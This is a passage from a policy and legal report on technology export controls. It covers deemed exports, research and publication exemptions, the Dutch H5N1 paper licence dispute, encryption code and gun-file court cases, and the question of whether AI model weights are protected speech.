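It then appointed a Deemed Export Advisory Committee, led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin. In December 2007 the committee concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose and recommended replacing it. It wanted stronger protection for a much shorter list of technologies, easier treatment for organisations with good internal controls, and a review of each person's foreign ties, not just their latest passport. BIS adopted some smaller suggestions but kept the basic rule.

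GAO returned to the subject in 2011 and recommended that Commerce use immigration records better to find employers who might need licences. Since February of that year, an employer petitioning for an H-1B or certain other work visas has had to certify on the form whether the job requires an export licence. This makes it harder for an employer to claim ignorance, but the certification is accurate only if the employer classifies its own technology correctly.

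The best-known prosecution of a professor for sharing know-how with foreign students was brought under ITAR, not the Commerce Department's deemed export rule. John Reece Roth of the University of Tennessee was working on an Air Force project to control the flight of drones with plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to change the airflow over a wing. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to project data and took project documents on a trip to China, although the university's export control officer had warned him. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he was sentenced to four years in prison. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2011, holding that prosecutors had to show Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the Munitions List. This requirement makes it difficult to prosecute a researcher who has honestly misunderstood the rules.

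### Exemptions for chip and quantum staff

BIS has recently been more lenient about sharing technology with foreign employees in the United States than about sending it abroad. Its October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking technology bound for China did not cover deemed exports. If no other control covers the technology, an American chip company can explain it to a Chinese engineer in Texas without a licence, but needs one to email the same explanation to Shanghai.

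According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), BIS and other agencies judged that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the harm from leaks under the exemption. BIS also argued that companies already had strong reasons to protect their secrets, and most public comments supported the exemption. The auditors accepted the policy decision but objected that BIS relied on companies' internal controls without a programme for assessing whether they worked. BIS at first declined to write a plan for reducing the risk, but in August 2024 it agreed to the auditors' recommendation to take further action.

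The auditors also examined 76 of the 17,801 licences of all kinds that BIS had approved for China over five years, and found that officials had followed the rules in every case. The auditors did not check what Chinese recipients later did with the technology.

In September 2024 BIS added quantum computers and gate-all-around transistors to its controls. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel that carries it, so engineers can make the transistor very small without too much current leaking. BIS applied the deemed export rule to some of the newly controlled technology, but issued general licences that let companies keep sharing much of it with their existing foreign staff, including Chinese nationals. Employers had to report to BIS on some of those staff. The licences meant that companies did not have to remove experienced engineers from projects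 overnight, although a new hire of the same nationality could still need an individual licence for some technology.

The January 2025 entry for model weights also made an exception for employees, but the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models affected the company's own foreign staff.

### Restrictions on giving help

Three sets of American rules control the assistance itself.

ITAR requires authorisation for defense services, which include helping foreign persons to design, make, repair, operate or use military items. The definition of an export, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade regulations, includes performing such a service in the United States or abroad. Training counts as a defense service, and it can require a licence even if every fact the trainer uses is public, because the State Department is controlling the organised help, which can save the recipient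 much trial and error.

In 2021 three former US intelligence and military personnel admitted providing unlicensed defense services to the United Arab Emirates. They had worked for a company there that built systems for breaking into phones and computers, and much of what they supplied was their own skill. They agreed to pay about $1.7 million and accept limits on their future work, and in return the Justice Department deferred prosecution.

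**Nuclear assistance.** The Energy Department's rules, known as Part 810, cover help with foreign civilian nuclear programmes as well as transfers of nuclear technology. They give general authorisation for some help to listed friendly countries but require specific permission for assistance to China. Szuhsiung Ho, a naturalised American engineer, recruited experts in the United States to advise a Chinese state-owned nuclear company on reactor and fuel design without that permission. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a two-year sentence.

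The EAR have traditionally applied to services as such in only a few situations. In its 2016 definitions rule, BIS explained that these were chiefly work related to missiles and chemical or biological weapons, and the servicing of items involved in a violation. In October 2022 BIS added a restriction on support for factories in China that make logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, or the more advanced kinds of memory.

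This restriction applies to "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, American companies and anyone in the United States. They need a licence to deliver, arrange delivery of or service items for such a plant, even if the items are foreign-made and outside the EAR. An American technician could therefore need a licence to repair a Japanese machine with no American parts. BIS has said that the restriction does not cover ordinary clerical work for Chinese chip companies.

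The restriction immediately led ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, to tell its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and led American toolmakers to withdraw staff from Chinese factories. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. One of them, Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC, later gave up his American citizenship, which removes the main basis for applying the restriction to his work in China. In October 2023 BIS exempted Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries.

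BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* states that China's main chipmakers scaled back their plans after the October 2022 controls. But those controls also cut off machines and parts, so this is weak evidence of the effect of withdrawing American staff. Chinese chipmakers also kept advancing. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

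BIS has since applied the same approach to AI. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* lists a May 2025 policy statement on chips used to train AI models. In that statement, BIS warned that US persons may need a licence to help train a model for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country if they know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning does not cover ordinary commercial AI work for a Chinese company.

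### Australia and Japan

Before 2024, Australia had no general licence requirement for sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 made it an offence to do so without a permit. The penalties, which include up to ten years in prison, took effect in March 2025. The Act also controls the passing on of certain technology that has already left Australia, and the help with military items that Australians abroad give to foreigners.

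The Australian law was part of a bargain in which Australia, Britain and the United States loosened defence trade controls among themselves. Its rule on sharing technology inside Australia exempts fundamental research, as well as citizens and permanent residents of 25 other countries. China and India are not among the 25, so universities that recruit many doctoral students there have more checking to do than companies whose foreign staff are mostly European.

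In Japan, a foreigner who worked in the country or had lived there for six months generally counted as a resident, so an employer could share controlled technology with that person without a licence. Since May 2022, Japan has required a licence to share it with residents under strong foreign influence. This covers anyone who has an employment contract with a foreign government or company and takes its orders, receives a quarter or more of their income from a foreign government, or acts in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

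The Japanese test applies to Japanese citizens too, so it could cover a Japanese professor with a large salary from a foreign state but would not cover a Chinese engineer with no such ties. It is closer to what Augustine's committee wanted than the American rule is, because it depends on whether somebody has a reason to pass technology on. But the employer has to find out private facts about money and contracts, which are harder to check than a passport, and will often have only the employee's signed statement.

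### Foreign talent and leakage

Turning away foreign researchers could seriously harm American AI research. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that in 2022 about 38 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that roughly 90 percent of Chinese scientists who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the country in 2017. More may be leaving now, but those who stay work mostly for American employers.

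Forcing people out of a country can spread know-how. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US military on rockets. In 1950 the government revoked his security clearance on suspicion of communist sympathies. In 1955, after five years under partial house arrest, he left for China, where he went on to lead the missile programme. Nobody knows whether he would have stayed if officials had treated him better, but he had applied for American citizenship before the accusations.

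There is less evidence about how much leakage deemed export licensing prevents, but leaks through employees do happen. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about its AI chips and data centres while he was secretly involved with technology companies in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. However, Google had hired him to work on its AI computing systems, and a licence would have allowed him to see what the job required. Closer monitoring of downloads might have caught him sooner, and it would work equally well for employees of any nationality.

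The rule can also lead employers to exclude more people than the law requires. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company's export compliance checks had discriminated against some lawful immigrants. Other applicants, including green card holders, may never learn that an employer rejected them out of caution.

Licensing by nationality is easiest to justify for a narrow technology that few people need to see and that a foreign rival could use quickly. In broader fields, where Chinese and other foreign researchers make up much of the workforce, the losses are likely to exceed the gains. Good access controls inside companies would protect both kinds of technology with less harm to recruitment, but someone outside the company has to test them.

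## The exemptions for published information and fundamental research

The deemed export rule and the licence requirements for sending technology abroad apply only to technology that is subject to the EAR. Published information and the results of research that scientists intend to publish fall outside the EAR, with few exceptions. A chip designer in Texas can therefore explain a circuit from a journal article to a Chinese colleague, or email the article to Shanghai, without a technology licence.

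### What counts as published

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published when it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further ...". This can be through a library, an open conference, a public website or a subscription that anyone can buy. Some encryption software and some files for making guns remain controlled even after publication.

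Information counts as published if people can get it, even if few do. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001), as BIS was then called, gave examples in official questions and answers that are no longer in the regulations. A conference for invited researchers could be open if anyone qualified could apply and attendees could take notes. It was not open if the organisers banned notes. A doctoral thesis was public if the university library kept it on open shelves and listed it in the catalogue.

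Price also used to affect whether information counted as published. In the guidance's example, a consulting firm printed handbooks on designing chip factories for about $500 each and sold them for $15,000. The handbooks were controlled because the price far exceeded the cost of copying and distribution. The current definition has no price limit, but a seller who makes buyers promise not to pass a handbook on is still restricting its dissemination.

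The definition also covers some information before it reaches the public. A manuscript already counts as published when its author sends it to foreign co-authors, editors, reviewers or conference organisers, intending to make it public if it is accepted.

### Research that is meant to be published

The exemption for fundamental research covers technology or software that comes out of such research if the researchers intend to publish it. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely in their field, and for which "the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security ...".

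The 2001 guidance said that a professor would probably not need a licence to discuss unpublished results on advanced ceramics with a visiting Chinese expert, but should assume that somebody would later debrief the visitor about anything of military value. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the results remain exempt even if every journal rejects a paper on them.

Company laboratories can qualify as well as universities. If a company decides to keep a result secret, however, that result becomes subject to the EAR. Many disputes are therefore about the terms of a research contract:

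| Term in the agreement | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| The sponsor may delay a paper temporarily to protect patent rights | None |
| The sponsor may check a draft for confidential data it supplied | None |
| The sponsor may keep new results as trade secrets | The results lose the exemption |
| A government funder may refuse permission to publish | The results are exempt only after the funder clears them |
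| A government funder limits foreign participation | The results are exempt only once the researchers have met that condition and are free to publish |
| The contract reminds researchers to obey export law | None |

Research institutions tend to be cautious about limits on foreign participants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff that the fundamental research exemption is unavailable if they have accepted any citizenship-based restriction on who may join the team.

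The exemption covers the results of research but not its inputs. A Chinese doctoral student can see every result of an open project on new transistors. But if the laboratory uses a controlled machine, it may need a licence to send the machine abroad or to show the student the manufacturer's unpublished technical data. The University of South Florida guide *Resources for SRAs* warns that the exemption doesn't cover controlled equipment.

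The same logic applies to information from a sponsor. Under the 2001 guidance, a company could give its own process data to a university team that included a Chinese scientist if it kept no right to stop the team from publishing the data. If it kept that right, it might need a licence.

Before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised these definitions in 2016, two commenters asked it to exempt physical objects that result from fundamental research. BIS refused because it thought the reasons for the exemption applied only to technology and software. A laboratory can therefore publish the design of a new chip freely but may still need a licence to send the prototype to a colleague abroad.

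### How universities won the exemption

The research exemption came out of a dispute between universities and the government. In February 1980 the Commerce Department warned the American Vacuum Society that it might need an export licence to admit Soviet bloc scientists to a small conference on bubble memory, a way of storing data in magnetic film. The society withdrew the scientists' invitations. The next year, the presidents of five leading research universities protested that such rules would disrupt teaching and research. In August 1982 the Defense Department objected to papers at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego, and authors withdrew about 100 papers.

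The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had by then asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, led the panel. Its 1982 report found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come from universities or open scientific communication.

The Corson report recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying the small part that needed secrecy. It also described a grey area where limited restrictions short of classification might be justified. A technology fell in that area only if it was moving quickly from basic science to application, had direct military uses or involved production techniques, and would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit. The United States also had to be the only source, or the other sources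 had to have equally secure controls.

President Reagan settled the policy in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It stated that, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security required control of federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, agencies were to use classification. They had to decide whether to classify a project before awarding the money, so that researchers would know the terms in advance. The directive did not include the Corson panel's grey area.

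The *Physics Today* editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone. But the directive's last sentence banned restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this exception a loophole and cited a cover memorandum in which the administration stressed that agencies could still use their statutory powers over unclassified information.

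That reading has lasted. Before the 2016 revision, one commenter argued that the government could restrict research it funded only by classifying it. BIS replied that this was wrong and that it could control unclassified technology for national security or foreign policy reasons. The directive therefore creates a strong presumption in favour of openness but leaves export control law in place, and researchers who accept limits on publication can still lose its protection.

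### Publishing what one may not email

The definition of "published" produces an odd result when an engineer knows a controlled chipmaking process that has never been made public. The engineer needs a licence to email it to one friend in Shanghai, but not to post it on a public website, where that friend and every chipmaker in China can read it.

Several people raised this after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its revised definitions in June 2015. One called internet posting a "loophole", because the website might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time for keeping the information up. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS nonetheless confirmed in its 2016 final rule that technology published in one of the listed ways is not subject to the EAR. The 2001 guidance had said even more explicitly that the rules did not cover technology "that is made public by the transaction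 in question".

Anyone with the right to publish ordinary dual-use technology can do so without getting a licence from BIS or notifying it, as long as the information is unclassified, open to the public and not on the Munitions List. BIS left it to other laws, such as those on trade secrets, to deal with posting by someone other than the rightful owner. Someone who breaks a publication limit in a government contract may also face civil or criminal penalties under other laws.

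The engineer also cannot avoid the licence requirement just by calling the friend a co-author. Sending a manuscript privately is exempt only if the author intends to make it public, and otherwise the email is an ordinary export.

The rule makes little sense as a way of limiting what rivals learn, since they can learn at least as much from a public post as from a private email. It works tolerably well because firms with valuable production know-how seldom want to give it away, which prevents most of the harmful publications that export law would allow. That protection is weaker when a firm expects to gain from publishing.

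### The narrower military rule

ITAR exempts information in the "public domain", a narrower category. It lists channels such as bookstores, libraries, patents and conferences in the United States, but does not mention the internet. ITAR's exemption for fundamental research covers accredited American universities and colleges but not company laboratories. According to the ITAR wording reproduced by Stony Brook University, university research does not qualify if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results.

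Information can enter the public domain through release "in any form" after approval by the responsible government agency. Lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether this provision also requires approval for other kinds of publication. Until 1984, a footnote in ITAR stated that authors were responsible for getting approval. The State Department removed the footnote after the Justice Department questioned its constitutionality.

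In June 2015 the State Department proposed to state explicitly that technical data released without government authorisation would not be in the public domain. It described this as a clarification of existing law. Critics read it as requiring people to ask permission before publishing, and thought it might also apply to those who repeated information without knowing that its first release was unauthorised. Thirty commenters objected in their submissions to BIS, although BIS, which was revising its own definitions at the time, had proposed nothing similar.

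The State Department left the provision out of its 2016 rule and planned to consult again. The proposal would have treated posting military information on a website the same way as emailing it, but only by giving officials control over what people could publish.

### The Dutch bird flu paper

The Netherlands required an export licence for a scientific paper on H5N1 bird flu. The virus seldom infects people, and those who catch it usually do so from birds. About 60 percent of the people known to have caught it by 2011 had died, though the rate among all infections was probably lower because mild cases often went uncounted. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air between mammals.

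Fouchier's team, with American government funding, altered the virus genetically and passed it between ferrets, whose airways are similar to those of humans. As few as five mutations could make the virus airborne, although none of the ferrets that caught it through the air died. Fouchier announced the result in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to the American journal *Science*.

The US government asked its biosecurity advisory board for advice, and in December 2011 the board recommended removing the details that would let others repeat the experiment. In March 2012, after seeing a revised manuscript and new evidence about the benefits, it voted 12 to 6 for publication. Charatsis points out in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that the American authorities did not use export controls against this paper or a similar one by Yoshihiro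 Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin.

The Dutch government required an export licence to submit the manuscript to *Science*. The EU's 2009 dual-use regulation listed the virus and the technology for producing it, and submission meant sending the manuscript outside the EU. Sending it without a licence carried a penalty of up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000, according to *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017).

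According to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, Fouchier said, "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript." But he applied under protest on 24 April 2012, the day after Dutch ministers brought international experts together to discuss the paper, and he had the licence three days later. The responsible minister, Bleker, told parliament in a short letter, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), that he had taken the American board's advice into account. *Science* published the paper in June.

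Officials had been deciding the case under a law made mainly for trade. That September, three ministers conceded in a letter, published as Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), that the Netherlands had no policy or detailed rules for dual-use research at the application, experimental or publication stage.

The Erasmus Medical Centre sued over the principle. EU law exempts information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", which it defines as work done mainly to discover basic principles or facts and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Fouchier said he was using published methods to try to understand how flu adapts to mammals. The government replied that the individual experiments had practical goals, even if the overall purpose was fundamental.

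In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government, holding that exemptions from a law against the spread of weapons should be narrow. The court found that although the methods were known, the team's choices had produced new results that were not yet in the public domain. It also held that making the virus airborne was a practical goal, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their research was basic, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported.

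An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment in July 2015 without deciding whether the licence requirement was lawful. Fouchier had been allowed to publish everything, so he had suffered no loss for a court to remedy, and the lower court should not have heard the case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher interviewed in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), said most people still assumed scientists had to apply for a licence.

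The Haarlem court's reading would leave very little basic research in an experimental science, because an experiment nearly always has a concrete task, such as growing a crystal or changing a gene, even when its purpose is to explain something. But Fouchier's position was also open to some doubt, because he had promoted the work as useful for disease surveillance and vaccines. Charatsis notes that an OECD manual with a very similar definition recognises "oriented" basic research, which is done in the hope of helping to solve practical problems. The EU definition does not settle whether such work qualifies.

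The public domain exemption could hardly have helped, because the EU definition covers only technology that "has" already been made available, and a paper worth publishing contains something new. The definition has no equivalent of the American provision for manuscripts submitted for publication.

Under the EAR, Fouchier would probably have needed no licence to submit the paper. American law does not distinguish between basic and applied research, and BIS removed both words from its definition in 2016 because they did not affect the outcome. Officials can usually tell from a contract whether researchers are free to publish, which is easier than judging their purposes. But danger is not part of the American test, so a method for making a virus more transmissible qualifies on the same terms as a paper on ceramics. Any restriction has to come from classification, funding conditions or the journal.

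Export licensing also fits publication badly, because a licence normally names a recipient and a journal has readers everywhere. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens. It is also unclear whether Fouchier would have needed a licence if he had chosen a Dutch journal, even though foreign readers could have seen the paper within minutes.

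Enemark proposes licences to share sensitive findings with a list of approved scientists, as a compromise between censorship and full publication. Such licences might have kept the method from amateurs while still letting laboratories that monitor flu see it. But somebody would have to choose the recipients fairly, and a long list would be hard to keep secure. World Health Organization advisers who discussed selective access in February 2012 thought setting it up would take time and international consultation.

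### Reasons for leaving open knowledge alone

One reason for the exemptions is that controlling public information is futile. According to the 2001 guidance, export controls cannot deny access to patents because anyone can read them and pass them on. This argument is convincing for information that many people have already copied, but less so for a page posted for an hour on an obscure website. It does not support the exemption for unpublished research, which a government could still keep from most foreign readers.

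People sometimes stretch the argument to new papers built from public information, as Fouchier did when he said that others had published his methods. Enemark objects that a paper can greatly reduce the time and skill a reader needs by assembling scattered information and explaining it clearly. That is a good reason to think before releasing such a paper, though restricting it afterwards would achieve little.

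Restricting publication also prevents less harm if a laboratory cannot repeat the work from the paper alone. *Dual-use research and the H5N1 bird flu* (Engel-Glatter, 2014) examines doubts about whether such restrictions work, including the role of the tacit knowledge needed to reproduce an experiment.

Directive 189 relied more on the claim that openness speeds a country's own science, which in turn supports its economy and security. This claim does justify sharing unpublished results, because scientists need to discuss work before it is finished. The Corson panel's finding that universities leaked little made the policy seem low-risk, but that finding concerned the Soviet Union around 1980. A country gains more from openness than its rivals do if it has better laboratories and factories for using the results. When a rival is equally capable and the step from research to application is short,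 that advantage is less certain, and the Corson panel allowed for exceptions in such fields.

The benefits of publishing can also depend on institutions outside science. Supporters of publishing the H5N1 paper said health officials could look for the dangerous mutations in wild viruses. Paul Keim, chairman of the American advisory board, doubted that surveillance was good enough to spot such a virus in time, or that vaccines and drugs could stop it.

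The remaining argument is that people should not need the government's permission to publish. It can protect a paper even if publishing it would do harm and would not help science. It is also the best explanation for treating a public website more leniently than a private email. How much protection it gives depends on the country. The Haarlem court accepted that licensing could delay research and restrict access to findings, but still gave priority to non-proliferation. An American agency that required a licence for a similar paper would have to justify that requirement under the First Amendment.

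## Encryption code, gun files and the limits set by free speech

American courts have dealt with that question mostly in disputes over files that people can read as information and machines can run as tools. The best-known cases involve encryption programs and digital gun designs, and lawyers on both sides of the argument over model weights rely on them.

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996 the State Department controlled strong encryption as a munition under ITAR, because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much searching as a 40-bit one.

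### The same code in a book and on a disk

In 1994 Phil Karn, an American engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with encryption source code printed at the back. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and needed no licence. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a munition. It pointed out that each program on the disk was in a separate file, ready to be compiled and run.

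Karn sued, arguing that anyone abroad could type in the code from the book. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against him. The judge assumed that the code was speech but held that the government was controlling the disk because it could help people encrypt messages, not because of any ideas in it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the rules had changed, and no higher court decided it.

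The disk saved a foreign reader some typing, but volunteers soon showed that printed code was enough to rebuild a program. Phil Zimmermann had written PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991. It spread abroad over the internet, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. In 1997 his company printed the source code of a new version in a set of books more than 6,000 pages long and exported them legally. Each line had a check code to catch scanning errors. About 70 volunteers in Europe spent roughly 1,000 hours scanning and proofreading the pages, then released a working program.

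### Bernstein, Junger and the meaning of prior restraint

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a graduate student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one.

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a ruling on gun files, the Third Circuit appeals court reviews the reasoning in *Bernstein*, a case about encryption source code. The *Bernstein* majority found that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely, test them and review one another's work. It expressed no opinion on object code, the compiled form. The dissenting judge called encryption source code a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

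The majority held that the licence requirement was an unlawful *prior restraint*, a rule that stops people from speaking until an official or a judge gives permission, rather than punishing unlawful speech afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, but the government can overcome that presumption. In March 1979, for example, a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information.

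In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set out the procedural safeguards that a licensing system for speech needs. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To refuse a licence, the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must rule promptly. Other cases require definite standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence just because they dislike the message.

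The encryption rules gave free speech little protection. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred the application to the President. An applicant could not ask a court to review a refusal.

Bernstein's famous victory has limited legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place.

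Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people can't.

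The Sixth Circuit nevertheless told the lower court to apply *intermediate scrutiny*, the test courts use when the government regulates something for reasons unrelated to the ideas it expresses. The rule must serve an important interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to. Few laws survive *strict scrutiny*, which usually applies when the government objects to what somebody is saying. Under that test, a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

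Intermediate scrutiny can give speech little protection. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech, in both source and object code. Under that standard, it still upheld a law against posting the program because the law was aimed at what the program could make a computer do.

### Today's rule for encryption code

The government gave up most of its encryption controls between 1996 and 2000. In December 1996 it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways for officials to recover the keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed exports of most retail products of any key length after a single review, and let people post source code online if they told the government where it was.

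The court cases, online commerce and foreign competitors that sold strong encryption all added to the pressure for these changes. The 56-bit limit also became hard to defend. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

Encryption still has its own rule on publication. It applies to software in entry 5D002, which covers most strong encryption that BIS has not moved to a lighter category:

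- **Source code** is outside the EAR once it is publicly available. If it uses "non-standard cryptography", meaning roughly a method that nobody has published and no recognised standards body has adopted, the publisher must also email BIS and a government encryption coordinator its web address or a copy. Until March 2021 all published source code in this entry required such a notice.
- **Object code** is outside the EAR only if it is publicly available and, as eCFR puts it, "the corresponding source code meets the criteria" for published source code.

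A developer who posts only the compiled version of a program in 5D002 is therefore subject to the EAR, though a licence exception may allow the export. Posting the source code as well removes the control. This makes sense as a way to protect open research and let officials see how a program works, though it is odd if the aim is to keep working tools from foreigners.

### Files that make guns

Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, founded Defense Distributed to publish gun designs for 3D printers. In May 2013 the group posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days, the State Department told the group to take the files down because posting them might be an unlicensed export of technical data under ITAR. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times.

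The company sued in 2015 and asked for an order letting it publish while the case continued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused, without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that a wrongful ban would harm the company only until the case ended, while files posted online could never be recalled. The Bucy panel had given the same reason for controlling know-how. But a court that always reasons this way can postpone the constitutional question for years, which the presumption against prior restraint is meant to prevent.

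The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow the files' release, but a group of states obtained a court order blocking it. In January 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms from ITAR to the EAR, whose general publication exemption would have let anybody post the files freely. BIS said its rule "does not deregulate the transferred items" and excluded gun files from the exemption. States sued again, and in March 2020 they obtained a second court order, which kept the files under ITAR despite the new rule. That order ended on 26 May 2021, when the Ninth Circuit's decision lifting it took effect (Federal Register, 2021).

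The exception, section 734.7(c), keeps a file subject to the EAR after publication if it meets all these conditions:

- It is software or technology for producing a firearm on the control list, or the frame or receiver of one (the part to which the others attach).
- Someone has posted it on the internet in an electronic format, such as AMF or G-code.
- It is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that uses it to produce the gun, frame or receiver.

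G-code lists the movements a machine carries out. AMF describes an object's shape, which ordinary software must slice into layers and turn into movements before a printer can start. Since the rule names AMF as an example, a file can presumably be "ready" even if a computer must first convert it automatically. It may be hard to say how much conversion is too much, particularly for design files that need a few adjustments by hand.

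### Does a person have to understand the file?

The gun exception suggests a test for separating information from tools. If the file is useless until a person understands it, it is closer to know-how. If a machine can carry it out for somebody who understands nothing, it is closer to an artifact. Four examples show how well the test fits the EAR:

| Published file | What a reader can learn | What a machine can do with it | Still subject to the EAR? |
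|---|---|---|---|
| Written recipe for a heat-resistant ceramic | The method, given some training | Nothing until people set up the process | No |
| Encryption source code | The method in exact detail | Run it after automatic compiling | No, but some unusual code requires a notice |
| Compiled encryption program in 5D002 | Very little without long analysis | Run it at once | Yes, unless its source code is also public and meets the conditions |
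| Printable file for a pistol frame | The shape of the part | Make the part, given plastic and a printer | Yes, if posted online |

The test fits the recipe and the pistol frame, but it is not a general principle of the EAR. A compiled program for designing chips is no longer subject to the EAR once its owner publishes it, even though a computer can run it immediately. Section 734.7(c) is an exception that BIS wrote for one kind of weapon, and it covers only electronic files posted online. A printed book of the same G-code therefore seems to be exempt, as Karn's textbook was.

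Software keeps making it easier to turn text that people can read into programs that computers can run. Volunteers used scanners to turn the PGP books back into a program, and AI models can now write working code from a description in plain English. The test is therefore better understood as a matter of how much skill and work the recipient still has to supply.

### The 2026 ruling on code

In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed sued, and the Third Circuit ruled unanimously against it on 12 February 2026.

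The court agreed that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but held that it does not cover purely functional code with "no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Judges must consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. The court rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to a musical score because, in its view, code can carry out a task without expressing anything, while a score has no purely functional use.

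The Third Circuit did not decide whether printable gun files are speech. The company had listed many file types, including plain text files about gun laws, without explaining which ones could program a printer or what those files expressed. The lower court had invited the company to add the missing facts, but the company declined.

Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to reverse the Third Circuit's ruling. The company argues that the First Amendment covers any code that communicates information, and that judges should consider what the code does only when deciding whether a particular restriction is justified. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a plaintiff who cannot show that the code is expressive loses before the government has to justify the restriction. The petition also reports that a federal court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's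 test two weeks after the ruling.

Another appeals court has confirmed that code can be speech, which Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes as some good news for technology companies. But companies in the Third Circuit now have to produce evidence that their code is expressive, which earlier cases had encouraged them to assume.

### The case that model weights are speech

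The First Amendment protects many things that need a machine to make sense of them, such as films and video games. Weights may still qualify for protection, then, even though a person who opens the file sees billions of numbers. An essay in Lawfare argues that large language models are a special case because they are models of expressive activity. Developers train them on human writing, and they produce more writing. On this view, a control on weights restricts something much closer to a library than to a machine tool, and should face strict scrutiny.

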